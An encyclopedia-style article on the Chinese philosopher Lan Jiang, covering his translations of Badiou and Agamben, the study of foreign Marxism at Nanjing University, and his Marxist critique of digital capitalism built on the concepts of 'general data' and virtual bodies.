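# Lan Jiang (蓝江): philosopher of Marxism and digital technology at Nanjing University

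## Education, academic posts and the study of foreign Marxism in China

Lan Jiang (蓝江; Lan is the surname) is a professor of philosophy at Nanjing University who writes on Marxism, contemporary left-wing European philosophy, and digital technology. From 2009 Lan translated and explained the French philosopher Alain Badiou, and later the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, for Chinese readers. In 2017 Lan began to publish a Marxist critique of digital capitalism, in which profit and power depend heavily on collecting and controlling data. Its central term is "general data", Lan's name for the pooled data that users' activity produces, which comes to exist independently of any one user. Lan has since extended the critique to artificial intelligence.

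### Foreign Marxism as a Chinese field

Lan works in foreign Marxism (国外马克思主义), the academic field in Chinese universities that studies Marxist and left-wing thought from outside China. Its most familiar subject is Western Marxism, the line of European thinkers that begins in the 1920s with Georg Lukács and Karl Korsch and includes the Frankfurt School, the German social critics around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. The field also covers Japanese Marxists, British historians, and French and Italian philosophers whose connection to Marx is sometimes loose.

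Chinese specialists in foreign Marxism both introduce foreign ideas and judge them. In *批判理论的界限* ("The Limits of Critical Theory"), Yu Wujin (俞) ranks the Frankfurt School as the largest and most influential school of Western Marxism, but he asks what its members all avoided rather than retelling its doctrines. He starts with practice, and distinguishes theory made to be acted on from theory that serves only a theoretical interest. *蓝江教授的国外马克思主义研究工作述评*, a review of Lan's research in Fudan University's report on the field for 2019, similarly holds that a good scholar of foreign Marxism keeps bringing in new topics and translations, and analyses them from a Marxist position with present-day problems in view. The review ranks Lan among the outstanding members of the field's younger generation.

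Scholars disagree about how far to follow the foreign philosophers. In *马克思哲学革命的当代启示*, a paper on what Marx's break with earlier philosophy means for China today, Li Chengwang (李, 2010) agreed that Chinese Marxists should learn from modern Western philosophy but warned them not to confuse it with Marx's. Li argued that Marx's critique loses much of its force if scholars turn his analysis of society into psychoanalysis, the analysis of language or cultural criticism. Li was not writing about Lan, but the warning closely fits Lan's interests, since Lan has written on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, on Agamben's philosophy of language and on film.

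The American philosopher Tom Rockmore took the opposite view in a lecture in Beijing in June 2011, published as *马克思主义之后的马克思* ("Marx After Marxism") (洛克莫尔, 2011). He argued that political Marxism had ended in the West and that scholars now had to stop Marx from disappearing with it. He wanted to recover a Marx who belongs to classical German philosophy and owes so much to Johann Gottlieb Fichte's idea of the active subject that one could, in a sense, call him a Fichtean. The Guangzhou journal *Modern Philosophy* printed both papers, which suggests that the field has room for opposing views.

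### The Nanjing department and its center

Nanjing University founded its Center for Studies of Marxist Social Theory in early 2005, and the Ministry of Education designated it a key research institute. An undated account on the center's website lists thirteen full-time members, four part-time members from the university and six from outside. They work on classic Marxist social theory, Marxist theories of China's modern development, and Marxist social criticism from abroad. The center describes itself as the authoritative institution in China in the last field, though Fudan University in Shanghai also has a Center for Contemporary Foreign Marxism.

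The center and the philosophy department share faculty, including the center's director, Zhang Yibin, who appears as a professor of philosophy in Nanjing University's *Department of Philosophy* listing. The department has other specialists in foreign Marxism. Nanjing University credits Zhang Liang with books on Western Marxism and the British New Left. Zhou Jiaxin, academic secretary of the Marxist philosophy section, studies contemporary Western radical thought and Marx's own texts.

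Nanjing's Center for Studies of Marxist Social Theory believed that Chinese scholars had not kept up with what foreign Marxists had written since the 1970s. In 2003, members of the Nanjing group divided that literature into late Marxism, post-Marxism, "post-Marxist thoughts" and postmodern Marxism. The group was already using the post-Marxist label when Lan applied it to Badiou in 2010. By the center's count, its members also translated more than 80 works of foreign social theory, including five volumes of the Japanese Marxist Wataru Hiromatsu and *The Making of the English Working Class*, a classic of British Marxist history.

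The other feature is the method of reading Marx's philosophy through his economics, as Zhang Yibin's *Back to Marx* (1999) and Tang Zhengdong's *From Smith to Marx* (2002) do. Wang Nanshi, a philosopher at Nankai University, singled out this approach in a lecture at Sun Yat-sen University in May 2013, according to a summary in *工作简报* (2013), the bulletin of that university's center for practical philosophy (中山大学实践哲学研究中心). Wang contrasted it with the mechanical materialism that Chinese textbooks had inherited, and with the habit of approaching Marx from classical German philosophy. Wang said that anyone who accepts the Nanjing approach has to consider Marx's political economy and philosophy together.

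An article by Sun Leqiang, who in 2011 held posts in both the center and the philosophy department, shows how this works in practice. Sun examined the *London Notebooks*, the excerpts and comments that Marx began to write in 1850 while studying economics. In 1847 Marx still accepted David Ricardo's view that the quantity of money determines prices. The economic crisis of that year discredited the Currency School, the British writers who had built banking policy on Ricardo's theory, and Marx turned to their opponents, the Banking School. By February 1851 he told Friedrich Engels that the quantity of metal money had almost no connection with the flow of precious metals or the balance of trade.

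Marx then criticised the Banking School as well, for calling money that passes between businesses "capital" and money that passes between businesses and consumers mere "money". He replied, in a manuscript of spring 1851, that both are means of circulation. Money becomes capital only where production yields surplus value, which comes from workers who receive the product of fewer days' labour than they put in. Sun's philosophical conclusion that capital is a relation between classes, not a thing, therefore derives from a dispute about banknotes. Sun added that Marx had not yet separated labour from labour power, the capacity to work that a worker sells, so the theory of surplus value was still incomplete. Lan later made a comparable argument about data, tracing the harm to the separation of data from the people who produce them.

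### Lan's position, grants and output

Lan belonged to the Nanjing philosophy department by 2015, according to the journal record of *三种马克思与共产主义* (Lan, 2015), an article on Badiou's reading of Marx. A Ministry of Education grant for research on contemporary Lacanian Marxism, which draws on Lacan's psychoanalysis, supported the article. The grant comes from a scheme for the ministry's key research institutes, so it probably ran through the Nanjing center, though it is not clear who led the project. Neither this record nor the Fudan review covers Lan's education, posts before Nanjing, year of arrival, honours, or editorial and society roles.

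Lan's publications are much better documented. The Fudan review credits Lan with 19 translated books, two monographs and more than a hundred articles on foreign Marxism as of about April 2020. The monograph count is too low even for that date, because the same review discusses three: a set of lectures on Agamben (2016), an introduction to Badiou (2018) and a book on digital capitalism (2020). The last had only just appeared, which may explain the discrepancy.

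Of the 19 translations, nine are of Badiou, five of Agamben and three of the French philosopher Jacques Rancière. A volume of essays by Gilles Deleuze was forthcoming. The China Project's *The world according to Lu Xinghua, China’s renegade philosopher* describes the following that contemporary European philosophers have among Chinese critics and amateur enthusiasts, who use "ABRZ" online as shorthand for Agamben, Badiou, Rancière and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, the only one of the four Lan has not translated.

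Lan's articles cover a wider range of subjects. More than thirty are about Badiou, and at least nineteen are about digital capitalism. Others discuss Deleuze, Lacan's theory of four kinds of discourse, Louis Althusser's way of reading texts for their symptoms, and films, including *Detroit* and *BlacKkKlansman*.

In his work on theories of acceleration, Lan introduced a foreign thinker and then disagreed with him, as scholars of foreign Marxism typically do. According to the Fudan review, he was the first in China to assess the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa's work on acceleration. Rosa holds that modernity is speed, that constant acceleration alienates people, and that the remedy is "resonance", which the review explains as bringing the rhythm of bodily life into step with that of society. Lan thought this was not radical enough and turned to Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who want the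 left to embrace capitalism's technical powers and push through alienation instead of keeping a critical distance. He left open whether their strategy could break the hold of digital capitalism.

The review praises Lan throughout and reports almost no criticism from other scholars, so its lists of titles and dates are more reliable than its judgments of Lan's influence.

### Historical materialism, alienation and biopolitics

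Historical materialism is Marx's view that the way a society produces its goods shapes its politics, law and ideas. People have to produce what they need to live before they can do anything else, and they do so within social relations in which some own the land, tools or factories and others work for them. Li stresses that Marx went beyond condemning money, which is only the surface of capitalist society. Marx asked how production keeps renewing the relations that turn money into capital. On this view, human nature also depends on the social relations in which people live, rather than being a fixed inner essence. A historical materialist studying a digital platform would start with who owns it and who does the work, then turn to users' beliefs.

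People are alienated when something they have made, or part of their own activity, becomes separate from them and gains power over them. In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx described workers as alienated from four things: the product, which belongs to someone else; the activity of working; their "species-being", the free and creative activity that Marx thought distinctively human; and other people.

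One source of the idea is Hegel's account of selling one's labour, which Rockmore quotes. Hegel wrote that I can let another person use my abilities for a limited time and remain my own person, but that giving up all my time would make my very personality someone else's property. Lukács built on this tradition in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), arguing that workers produce the social world that dominates them, so human activity causes alienation and can also end it once workers understand their own position.

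Marxists disagree about how much of this survives in Marx's later economics. Althusser held that Marx abandoned the philosophy of man and came to analyse capitalism as a system that individuals do not drive. Rockmore concedes that capital takes the active role in the later writings, but maintains that human beings remain central to Marx's theory throughout. The dispute matters for Lan, who applies the early concept of alienation to data and uses Marx's later political economy to explain it.

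Biopolitics (生命政治) is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for power that manages the life of populations. Foucault had earlier studied discipline, which trains individual bodies in places such as prisons, schools and barracks. Biopolitics works through things that statistics can track, such as birth rates and illness, and can steer people without training each of them. Lan translated an essay by Daniel Defert, Foucault's partner, about how the term entered Foucault's work. While lecturing in São Paulo in 1974, Foucault learned that some doctors were helping Brazil's military government design torture, and he began to speak of biopolitics in the lectures that followed.

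Other philosophers changed the idea of biopolitics considerably. Agamben put "bare life" (赤裸生命) at its center, meaning life that has lost its legal and political protection. The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito used the model of immunity, in which a community protects itself much as a body does. Lan traced this development from Foucault to Esposito and then asked how it fits with Marx. In an article on production and government, Lan answered using Žižek's notion of parallax, the shift in how an object looks when the observer moves. Lan argued that Marx's critique of political economy and Foucault's critique of biopolitics are two views of the same capitalist society, and that neither can replace the other. Lan later added that biopolitics and digital capitalism were beginning to merge, and that a critique starting from biopolitics alone misses where capitalism is vulnerable.

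## Translating and interpreting Badiou and Agamben, from 2009

In 2009, when few scholars in mainland China had written on Alain Badiou, Lan published *回归柏拉图：事件、主体和真理* ("Return to Plato: Event, Subject and Truth"). The Fudan reviewer calls it the first fairly complete account of Badiou's core ideas in Chinese scholarship. In Taiwan, Liu Chi-hui (劉紀蕙, 2009) compared Lacan and Badiou in *從拉岡到巴迪烏* ("From Lacan to Badiou"), a paper dated that October. West Heavens' *Lu Xing-Hua* (2013) describes Lu Xinghua of Tongji University as the major promoter of Badiou and Rancière in Chinese academia. The claim that Lan was first is therefore best limited to full outlines of Badiou's system published on the mainland.

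Lan followed it with "Who Is Alain Badiou?", which presents Badiou in five fragments: his left-wing family, his discipleship under Althusser, his fervent Maoism, his turn to mathematics, and his later work on "worlds". His interest in mathematics goes back further than this order suggests, since Monoskop's *Alain Badiou* lists a 1969 book on the epistemology of mathematics.

### Badiou's event, subject and truth

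Lan presented Badiou as wanting to restore ontology, the theory of what it is for anything to be, to philosophy. Plato had used mathematics to lead the mind from opinion to truth. In *Being and Event* (1988), Badiou went further and held that mathematics, specifically set theory, is ontology.

In set theory, all sets are built from the empty set, so the elements of a set are themselves sets and there are no basic, indivisible units. Badiou infers that being is pure multiplicity, and that a nation or a family is one thing only because some operation counts it as one. He calls a multiplicity with such a count a "situation". Every situation also has a "state", which counts groups of members rather than single members. He intends the word in its political sense too. A set of three elements has eight subsets, and Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than elements.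 For infinite sets, the standard axioms (ZFC) do not determine how many more. Badiou concludes that the state always exceeds what it governs, by an amount that nobody can measure.

The count also misses things. Badiou imagines a family whose members are all undocumented. The family appears in public as a group, but no official record contains any of the people in it. An event can start from a site like this. Badiou defines an event as a multiplicity made up of the elements of its site plus the event itself. The French Revolution, for example, includes the crowds and decrees of the years after 1789, along with "the Revolution", the participants' own name for what they were doing. An axiom of ZFC set theory forbids a set from being a member of itself, so the theory cannot describe an event. People inside the situation cannot prove that an event has happened, so someone has to decide that it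 has.

The decision is followed by fidelity, in which people check each element of the situation for a connection to the event. The connected elements gradually make up a truth. Badiou calls this truth "generic" because no description in the situation's existing language picks out exactly its members. Nobody could have deduced it from what was already known. The subject is a finite stretch of this work, which may involve many people, rather than an individual mind. Such truths arise in politics, science, art and love. *What is 'the subject' the name for?* (2011) also treats truth, event and subject as the three concepts that unify the philosophy, so Lan's title matched a standard reading.

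In *Alain Badiou and the Miracle of the Event*, the French Marxist Daniel Bensaïd (2004) objected that an event cut off from its historical conditions is hard to tell from a miracle. If nothing in the situation explains why a revolution breaks out, nobody can prepare for one. *Philosophy and Revolution* argues instead that Badiou does not fully work out what the retreat of revolutionary politics means for philosophy. Bensaïd's objection is more serious for a historical materialist, and Lan later made a similar charge against the whole field.

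In the 2015 article on three Marxes, Lan explains Badiou's claim that "Marx" is a collage of three figures. One is a philosopher of history influenced by Hegel, and another continues the economics of Adam Smith and David Ricardo. The third, whom Badiou thinks scholars neglect and wants to bring back, is a political militant guided by the idea of communism. This is hard to reconcile with the Nanjing practice of reading Marx's philosophy through his economics, since Badiou separates the militant from the economist.

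Lan also applied the theory to films. An essay on *The Devotion of Suspect X*, in which a physicist pursues a mathematician, treats the two men as two ways of making the world visible and takes the ending to show that reason never quite catches up with feeling. Another essay uses the film *Upside Down* to explain that Badiou counts love among the sources of truth because a couple creates a new world that had no place in the established order.

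### Three versions of the subject

Badiou kept revising his theory of the subject, and Lan sorted the revisions into versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0.

Version 1.0 comes from *Theory of the Subject* (1982). In it, any order assigns places, and a subject appears when something breaks out of its assigned place, although the order may pull it back. *A brief genealogy of the category of the subject* contrasts this risk-taking subject with Althusser's, which is largely a passive victim of state oppression.

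Version 2.0, from *Being and Event*, has the formula S → S(♀). S is the old situation, ♀ is the generic truth that a subject has been assembling, and S(♀) is the situation with that truth added. Badiou took the construction from the mathematician Paul Cohen, who used it in 1963 to show that ZFC cannot prove Cantor's continuum hypothesis. Adding a generic set to a model of the axioms can make statements true that the axioms alone leave open. For Badiou, political or scientific work changes a situation in the same way, by adding something that the situation's old language could not identify.

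In *Logics of Worlds* (2006), the source of version 3.0, Badiou distinguishes three kinds of subject by their response to an event. The faithful subject works out the event's consequences, while the reactive subject denies that anything new was needed. The obscure subject tries to destroy what is new in the name of a supposedly eternal body, such as a nation or a god. Badiou could now describe the enemies of an event as subjects too.

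Lan concluded that the versions differ in form but share an inner consistency. The idea of a break with an existing order persists across them, which supports this conclusion. However, *Theory of the Subject* recognised only political subjects, whereas the later books allow four kinds of truth. *Had we but worlds enough, and time, this absolute, philosopher…* describes the 2006 book as seriously revising some of the claims made in 1988. The European Graduate School's *Alain Badiou* places the 1982 book among the supplementary works, outside the main system. Lan's numbering is useful for teaching, but it makes Badiou's development look smoother than it was.

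Beijing Normal University Press published Lan's introduction to Badiou, *忠实于事件本身* ("Faithful to the Event Itself"), in 2018. It starts with Badiou's debts to Althusser's Marxism, Lacan's psychoanalysis and set theory after Cantor. It then works through the ZFC axioms to the theory of the event, and ends with politics, science, art and love. The Fudan reviewer calls it the first systematic Chinese monograph on Badiou's early thought.

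### The Badiou translations

The nine Badiou translations range from the technical main work to short lectures. The dates below refer to the first French or German editions.

| Work | Lan's Chinese title | First edition |
|---|---|---|
| *Being and Event* | 存在与事件 | 1988 |
| *Manifesto for Philosophy* | 哲学宣言 | 1989 |
| *Metapolitics* | 元政治学概述 | 1998 |
| *The Century* | 世纪 | 2005 |
| *Philosophy in the Present* (with Žižek) | 当下的哲学 | 2005 |
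| *Pocket Pantheon* | 小万神殿 | 2008 |
| *Second Manifesto for Philosophy* | 第二哲学宣言 | 2009 |
| *In Praise of Mathematics* | 数学颂 | 2015 |
| *The True Life* | 何为真正生活 | 2016 |

The Chinese edition of *The True Life* came out in August 2019, according to Goodreads. It combines three lectures to young people with a sequel on how they can understand the world they live in.

This book has also drawn the most detailed criticism. In a post on the Chinese review site Douban, an anonymous reader compared the first chapter of a 2021 printing with the English and French editions and listed nearly thirty faults. The reader doesn't name the book or the translator, but the chapter is the first in *The True Life*, so the translation is almost certainly Lan's. Some of the faults are typing errors or matters of taste, but others reverse the meaning. Badiou wrote that young people are now a little more homogeneous,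 but the Chinese version has them sharing less, and "eternal adolescence" became eternal adulthood. The translation also omits half a sentence about the Algerian War.

The worst error reverses Badiou's argument in the chapter. Badiou argues that modern societies have no ceremony of initiation into adulthood, and that this absence is double-edged because it leaves the young in endless adolescence. In the Chinese version, initiation itself is the double-edged sword, and it subjects the young to adults.

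The reader roughly estimated that about 70 percent of the meaning survives, but admitted to being a beginner in French. One chapter is also a small sample. Still, the reader prints the originals beside the Chinese, so anyone can check the reversals, and the original is easy to understand. *Being and Event* is far harder, and a single misplaced negation there could spoil a proof. The Fudan reviewer praised Lan's respect for the original works but included no such comparison of texts.

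Lan's three translations of Rancière are *Figures of History*, *Aesthetics and Its Discontents* and *The Aesthetic Unconscious*. The Deleuze collection *Two Regimes of Madness* was due from Nanjing University Press in 2020.

### Agamben: the oath and bare life

Chinese readers first noticed Agamben for his concept of bare life. In a 2013 article, *语言哲学下的生命政治* ("Biopolitics under the Philosophy of Language"), Lan argued that Agamben's philosophy of language is more fundamental, and proposed it as a direction for Marxist philosophy of language. According to Lan, philosophers since Ludwig Wittgenstein had reduced the philosophy of language to the study of signs and their use. Agamben asked what happens to living beings when they begin to speak, and his answer centers on the oath.

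Speakers can lie or break promises, so words need some guarantee. An oath commits the speaker to the truth of a statement without adding information to it. Agamben rejects the usual explanation that oaths get their force from the gods, as No Subject's *The Sacrament of Language* notes. He thinks religion and law developed later, to enforce a bond between words and deeds that speech itself had made necessary. *Language and anthropogenesis Agamben's profanity* defends the strong form of this thesis, that language was originally an oath and human beings became human through this ethical relation to their own words. Agamben accepts that oaths are in decline but, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Giorgio Agamben* (2018), he thinks their history helps explain present institutions.

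The curse that goes with an oath links it to bare life. The curse falls on anyone who swears falsely, and in archaic Rome such a person could become *sacer*, meaning that anyone could kill them without committing murder but no one could offer them as a sacrifice. Agamben built his account of bare life on this figure, *homo sacer*. Lan therefore held that breaking an oath is what turns life into bare life, and that readers cannot properly understand Agamben's biopolitics without the theory of the oath.

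Agamben himself explained bare life differently in *Homo Sacer* (1995), as the result of the sovereign's power to suspend the law and leave people exposed to violence. His book on the oath appeared thirteen years later, though he had been writing about language since the 1970s, which supports Lan's view of where his deeper interests lie. But readers can follow and dispute Agamben's argument about emergency powers, the best-known part of his work, without any theory of oaths. Lan's case is therefore stronger as an account of how Agamben's ideas are connected than as a claim about what readers need to know to understand that argument.

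Lan also found a common pattern in the rest of Agamben's work. Infancy lies between the animal and the speaking human, bare life between existing and perishing, and the nymph in Agamben's writings on images between human and animal. Lan calls these in-between positions "thresholds" (门槛). *阿甘本五讲* ("Five Lectures on Agamben", 2016) joins language, biopolitics and images in one account. Lan also wrote articles on Medusa and the nymph (2015) and on the end of poetry (2018). In 2020 Lan used *stasis*, the Greek word for civil war, to interpret the United States under Donald Trump as a new kind of empire.

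Agamben's influence is also clear in Lan's *什么是生命政治* (2022) ("What Is Biopolitics"). Its history begins with the separation of politics from the household, which kept biological life out of public affairs. In modern times phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, helped Europeans divide "civilised" societies from "savage" ones, so biology now determined who counted as political. Lan then turns to the prisons and files that Foucault studied, and ends with government by data.

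Chongqing University Press published Lan's translations of *Nymphs* and *The Sacrament of Language*, Agamben's book on the oath, in 2016. *The Open*, *Taste* and *What Is Philosophy?* followed in 2019. Lan usually wrote about these books as well as translating them, with articles on *The Open* and on the theory of the voice in *What Is Philosophy?*

The Fudan reviewer credits the Chinese editions with setting off a wave of research, because articles on Agamben became numerous in a Chinese journal database from 2016. The timing fits, but Lan's were not the only translations. Zhi Yunbo's (支运波) 2017 article on Agamben's theory of gesture, *迈向生命政治与生命诗学*, cites a 2014 Chinese edition of *Potentialities* translated by Wang Liqiu and others. Like Lan, Zhi traced a path from language to biopolitics.

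### From introducing theory to restating it in Chinese terms

In 2023, Lan argued in *Innovating Paradigms in the Study of Foreign Marxism* that translating and introducing foreign theory was no longer enough, and that the field should reinterpret it in a Chinese "discourse system". Lan criticised earlier scholars for studying texts while neglecting the history behind them, and warned that foreign thinkers read Marx through the assumptions of their own societies. Lan's example is the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who read the young Marx as a humanist and contrasted him with the Marx who wrote *Capital*.

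In *Foreign Marxism Research from the Perspective of China's Independent Knowledge System*, a 2024 article posted in English in March 2025, Lan supported the argument with a history of the field. Chinese editions of Lukács existed by 1963, but their translator treated him as a "revisionist" within Marxism. Foreign Marxism research became a separate field only in the 1980s, when scholars such as Xu Chongwen used Western Marxism to understand the capitalism China was opening up to. Lan concludes that the field has always depended on Chinese problems, and criticises younger scholars who translate a thinker merely to fill a "gap".

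Lan distinguishes three ways to work on other thinkers. Scholars can repeat a thinker's ideas in the thinker's own terms, connect several thinkers in a history they construct themselves, as Zhang Yibin and others did for theories of capitalism, or argue with the thinker, which Lan prefers. Lan tries this with the Japanese Marxist Kohei Saito, who proposes "degrowth communism", in which people accept limits on production and consumption. Lan replies that Saito exaggerates the exploitation of nature, overlooks exploitation at work, and offers a remedy unsuited to China. The second objection addresses Saito's theory, but the third shows at most that China would not want the remedy, and leaves open whether Saito is right about growth.

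Lan's career began with the kind of work that these articles call insufficient. The Fudan reviewer values the 2009 article for filling a gap, and the book on Badiou starts from philosophical sources and axioms rather than French capitalism. "Who Is Alain Badiou?" gave some political background, and Lan's defence of early translators as necessary in their time could also apply to this work. But the field was three decades old by 2009, and Lan does not explain why China needed Badiou then. The 2024 article lists Badiou and Agamben among thinkers whose visions of communism are more or less "utopian", without mentioning that Lan had translated fourteen of their books.

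The proposed alternative still relies on European models. Lan arranges the field on Descartes's coordinate axes, with historical analysis on the vertical axis and Chinese problems on the horizontal. Lan then borrows Lacan's three registers, treating Chinese problems as the Real, Chinese discourse as the Symbolic, and the dream of China's future as the Imaginary. In Lacan, however, the Real is what escapes every description, and the Imaginary is where people mistake a flattering image for themselves. Lan uses the Real to mean solid ground and the Imaginary to mean an inspiring picture, which loses most of what Lacan meant. The specifically Chinese content comes mainly from Party documents and policy goals such as common prosperity, which set aims for research but do not yet supply concepts for it.

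## The turn to digital capitalism, 2017 to 2020

Lan's studies of biopolitics had given Marx and Foucault equal weight. In an article on communism, Lan argued that communism presupposes something people have in common, whereas modern political philosophy begins with the separate individual. Lan concluded that achieving communism requires a critique of biopolitics as well as of political economy. From 2017 Lan put political economy first, no longer thinking a critique of biopolitics sufficient on its own. Such a critique can describe how an authority counts, sorts and steers people, but explaining who owns the resulting records and who makes money from them requires an analysis of capital.

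Lan turned to digital capitalism in *数字异化与一般数据* ("Digital Alienation and General Data", 2017), subtitled a prelude to the critique of digital capitalism. There Lan traces digital capitalism back to population statistics, the main instrument of biopolitics. A government that counts births and deaths turns lives into figures that officials can compare and act on without knowing the people counted. This history helps explain how people came to be treated as data, but not why companies later profited from it, since states had collected such figures for generations without digital capital appearing. Lan introduced the concept of "general data" in the same article to explain that.

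The American scholar Dan Schiller introduced the term "digital capitalism" in *Digital Capitalism* (1999), and the Fudan review dates Chinese research on the subject to a translation in 2000. In the reviewer's opinion, Lan stood out in China for trying to build the critique of digital capitalism on Marx's political economy while keeping the critique of biopolitical government.

### Virtual body, general data, digital capital

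Lan set out the whole theory in a 2018 article in *Philosophical Research*. The article's title names the theory's three concepts, and the article begins with the virtual body (虚体), the digitally constructed identity through which a person acts and trades on platforms. A simple example is an account with a purchase history, a rating and payment details. The platform deals with the account, and strangers can trade because the same system recognises both their accounts.

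Everything a virtual body does leaves a trace. Cloud computing combines and processes these traces. Lan calls the result general data (一般数据), after two of Marx's terms, and argues that it exists independently of the minds of the people who left the traces.

One is "labour in general". Marx credited Adam Smith with seeing that wealth comes from labour as such, whether people farm, trade or manufacture. Marx thought this abstraction had become real in modern economies, where workers move from one kind of job to another. Data become general in a comparable way when a system can process a click regardless of whose it is. The other, "general intellect", comes from Marx's manuscripts of 1857–58. It refers to a society's accumulated knowledge, which capitalists build into machinery, so that workers face it as something foreign.

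Lan's argument relies more on general intellect, because the concept already describes something that people produce together and then encounter as someone else's property. Wang Yuting (2026) has since extended the same manuscripts to data in *从"机器论片段"到"数据论片段"* ("From the 'Fragment on Machines' to the 'Fragment on Data'"), with algorithms replacing the rhythm of the machine as the means of disciplining work. The analogy is loose in one respect, since scientists and engineers understand the knowledge they contribute, while most people who leave traces online don't know what those traces add up to.

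Digital capital (数字资本) appears when someone seizes general data and profits from owning them. Lan ranks it as the third form of capital to dominate the economy, after industrial and financial capital. In an article on social being in the digital age, Lan describes these data, the traces of everyone who takes part in the internet, as an "actor-network", a term associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour. The network has power over each participant, and even over industrial and financial capital. It becomes digital capital when an owner can hold and use that power.

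Lan uses the example of Amazon, according to Yu Bin (2021), a critic at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in *"数字劳动"与"数字资本"的政治经济学分析* ("A Political-Economic Analysis of 'Digital Labour' and 'Digital Capital'"). When a customer buys something on the site, Amazon recommends similar goods based on data produced by hundreds of millions of anonymous users, and sells more as a result. Lan concludes that owning such data puts digital capitalists at the top of the whole chain of capital.

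A map app illustrates all three steps, though the example is not Lan's. When a driver signs in, the app builds a virtual body, which is an account with a home address, a workplace, usual routes and a current position. As the car moves, the phone reports its speed. One slow driver may be looking for a parking space, but thousands of reports from the same road reveal a traffic jam, and months of reports show when the jam is likely to return. This pool of reports is general data. No single driver could have made it, and it remains if any one of them deletes the app. The company turns it into digital capital by selling traffic forecasts to delivery firms or charging restaurants for a prominent place on the map.

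Collecting data does not always produce digital capital. In *论大数据作为生产要素的资本化及其双重影响*, a paper on how big data turns into capital, Wang Wenchen and Ma Mengxue (2022) distinguish between mere data, data that serve production, and data that work as capital. They note that public-service platforms played a different role during the Covid-19 pandemic. If a city collected the same road data only to time its traffic lights, it would have general data but no digital capital. Lan's theory needs this distinction because otherwise any large database would look like capital.

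### Two critiques of alienation

Lan uses the term digital alienation (数字异化) for what happens when data separate from the people who produced them and gain power over them. According to the Fudan review, Marxists already had two ways of criticising alienation. The young Marx criticised the relations of production, which determine who owns and who works. Lukács criticised the productive forces, including the mechanised, calculated way of working that breaks up a worker's experience. Lan found the same division in criticism of digital life, and named the two approaches the critique of political economy and the critique of existence. The contrast is too sharp for Lukács, who began from Marx's analysis of the commodity, but it separates two easily confused questions: what screens and algorithms do to a human being's way of existing, and how data came to belong to someone other than their producers.

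Lan chose political economy because he thought only this approach identifies the separation of data from their producers as the cause of alienation. If ownership is the problem, people can keep the technology and change who controls it, whereas they should use less of it if the technology itself alienates them. A driver who deletes the map app no longer has to follow its directions, but the company still has the pool of data and other drivers still depend on it.

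Lan's remedy is therefore to share general data. In the 2018 article, Lan proposed sharing what virtual bodies jointly produce. Lan developed this into "collaborative sharing" (协同共享) in the article on social being, where the data network returns to the connected individuals who take part in it. Lan thought nothing else could break the digital monopolies. Elsewhere, Lan called the goal a "communism of sharing" and asked whether artificial intelligence might help bring about socialism.

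These formulas give an aim but little detail on how to reach it. Giving every driver a copy of all the traces would expose where other drivers live and work. Publishing only the finished traffic map would avoid that but leave the company in charge of the software and servers. An open pool of data would also be most useful to those with the most computing power, often the companies Lan wants to weaken.

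Other Chinese Marxists have since moved the discussion towards ownership. Bao Weijie (2025), in *数字经济时代马克思主义所有制理论的创新发展*, a paper on the Marxist theory of ownership, notes a debate about whether data, as a new means of production, should be private or public. In *"数据石油论"隐喻叙事的三重逻辑批判*, Wang Chen (2026) attacks the saying that data are the new oil because it hides the human labour in data and makes them seem ownerless before companies took them. Wang wants the people to own and govern data in common as well as share them. Unlike a call for sharing alone, this proposal at least specifies who would decide what happens to the pooled data.

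Lan is dissatisfied with Hartmut Rosa's remedy of resonance for a similar reason. Living in step with a faster society may make life more bearable, but it does not change who owns the technology that sets the pace. The left accelerationists Williams and Srnicek, whom Lan began to introduce in 2018, are closer to the idea of sharing data because they too would keep the technology. But they treat alienation as a positive force, whereas Lan wants to end the separation that produces it.

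### The monster and the security mechanism

Lan still took up questions of existence. A 2018 essay, *环世界、虚体与神圣人* ("Umwelt, Virtual Body and Homo Sacer"), outlines what Lan calls a "monsterology" of the digital age. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular creature perceives it. The Umwelt of a tick contains little more than the smell, warmth and skin of a passing mammal. Agamben discusses Uexküll's tick in *The Open*, and Lan's article on that book moves from the animal to the human and then to the monster.

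In the essay, Lan argues that the digital environment deprives people of their Umwelt and replaces it with one made up of connections between virtual bodies. Marx described a society in which relations between things rule relations between people. Lan thinks virtual bodies now rule instead, and hollow out the selves of the people behind them. People reduced to Agamben's bare life become monsters, who live in the cracks of the digital Umwelt and wander beyond its borders. They are both excluded and frightening, a combination Lan takes from *homo sacer*. Someone without a phone in a city where every shop and bus requires one comes close to what Lan seems to mean.

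Lan calls the monster the only workable way beyond the rule of virtual bodies, because it might destroy the smooth surface of the digital interface. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people overcome digital alienation by sharing general data. Sharing requires users organised enough to take over a network, but the monster has no place in the network. The Fudan review reports both proposals without addressing this tension. The essay is better as a description of exclusion than as a political strategy, because being shut out of a system doesn't give anyone control over it.

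Another article, on "digital biopolitics" in the age of intelligent technology, starts from Foucault instead of Agamben and takes up the statistical side of biopolitics, which Foucault called security mechanisms. One of Foucault's examples is smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century, when officials began to calculate death rates and risks for whole groups and tried to keep them within acceptable limits. Lan argues that this way of governing was still undeveloped in Foucault's time and that digital technology has given it a new form. A map app is a good example, since it can thin out traffic by suggesting different detours to different drivers, without closing a road or punishing anyone. But the app also keeps a detailed record of each driver, which Foucault's statisticians did not need. Unlike in the monster essay, Lan concludes here that people have to look for hope inside the life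 that algorithms control.

### The book and its readers

Lan brought this work together in *一般数据、虚体与数字资本* ("General Data, Virtual Bodies and Digital Capital"), a critique of digital capitalism from the standpoint of historical materialism. According to the Fudan review, Jiangsu People's Publishing House issued it in 2020, but the review was itself written that year, so the book may have come out later. It covers alienation, the political economy of digital capital, digital biopolitics, the possibility of digital socialism, digital currency and digital reproduction. Lan's articles from the period also cover the crisis of representative democracy in the West, the relation between players and video games, and 5G networks.

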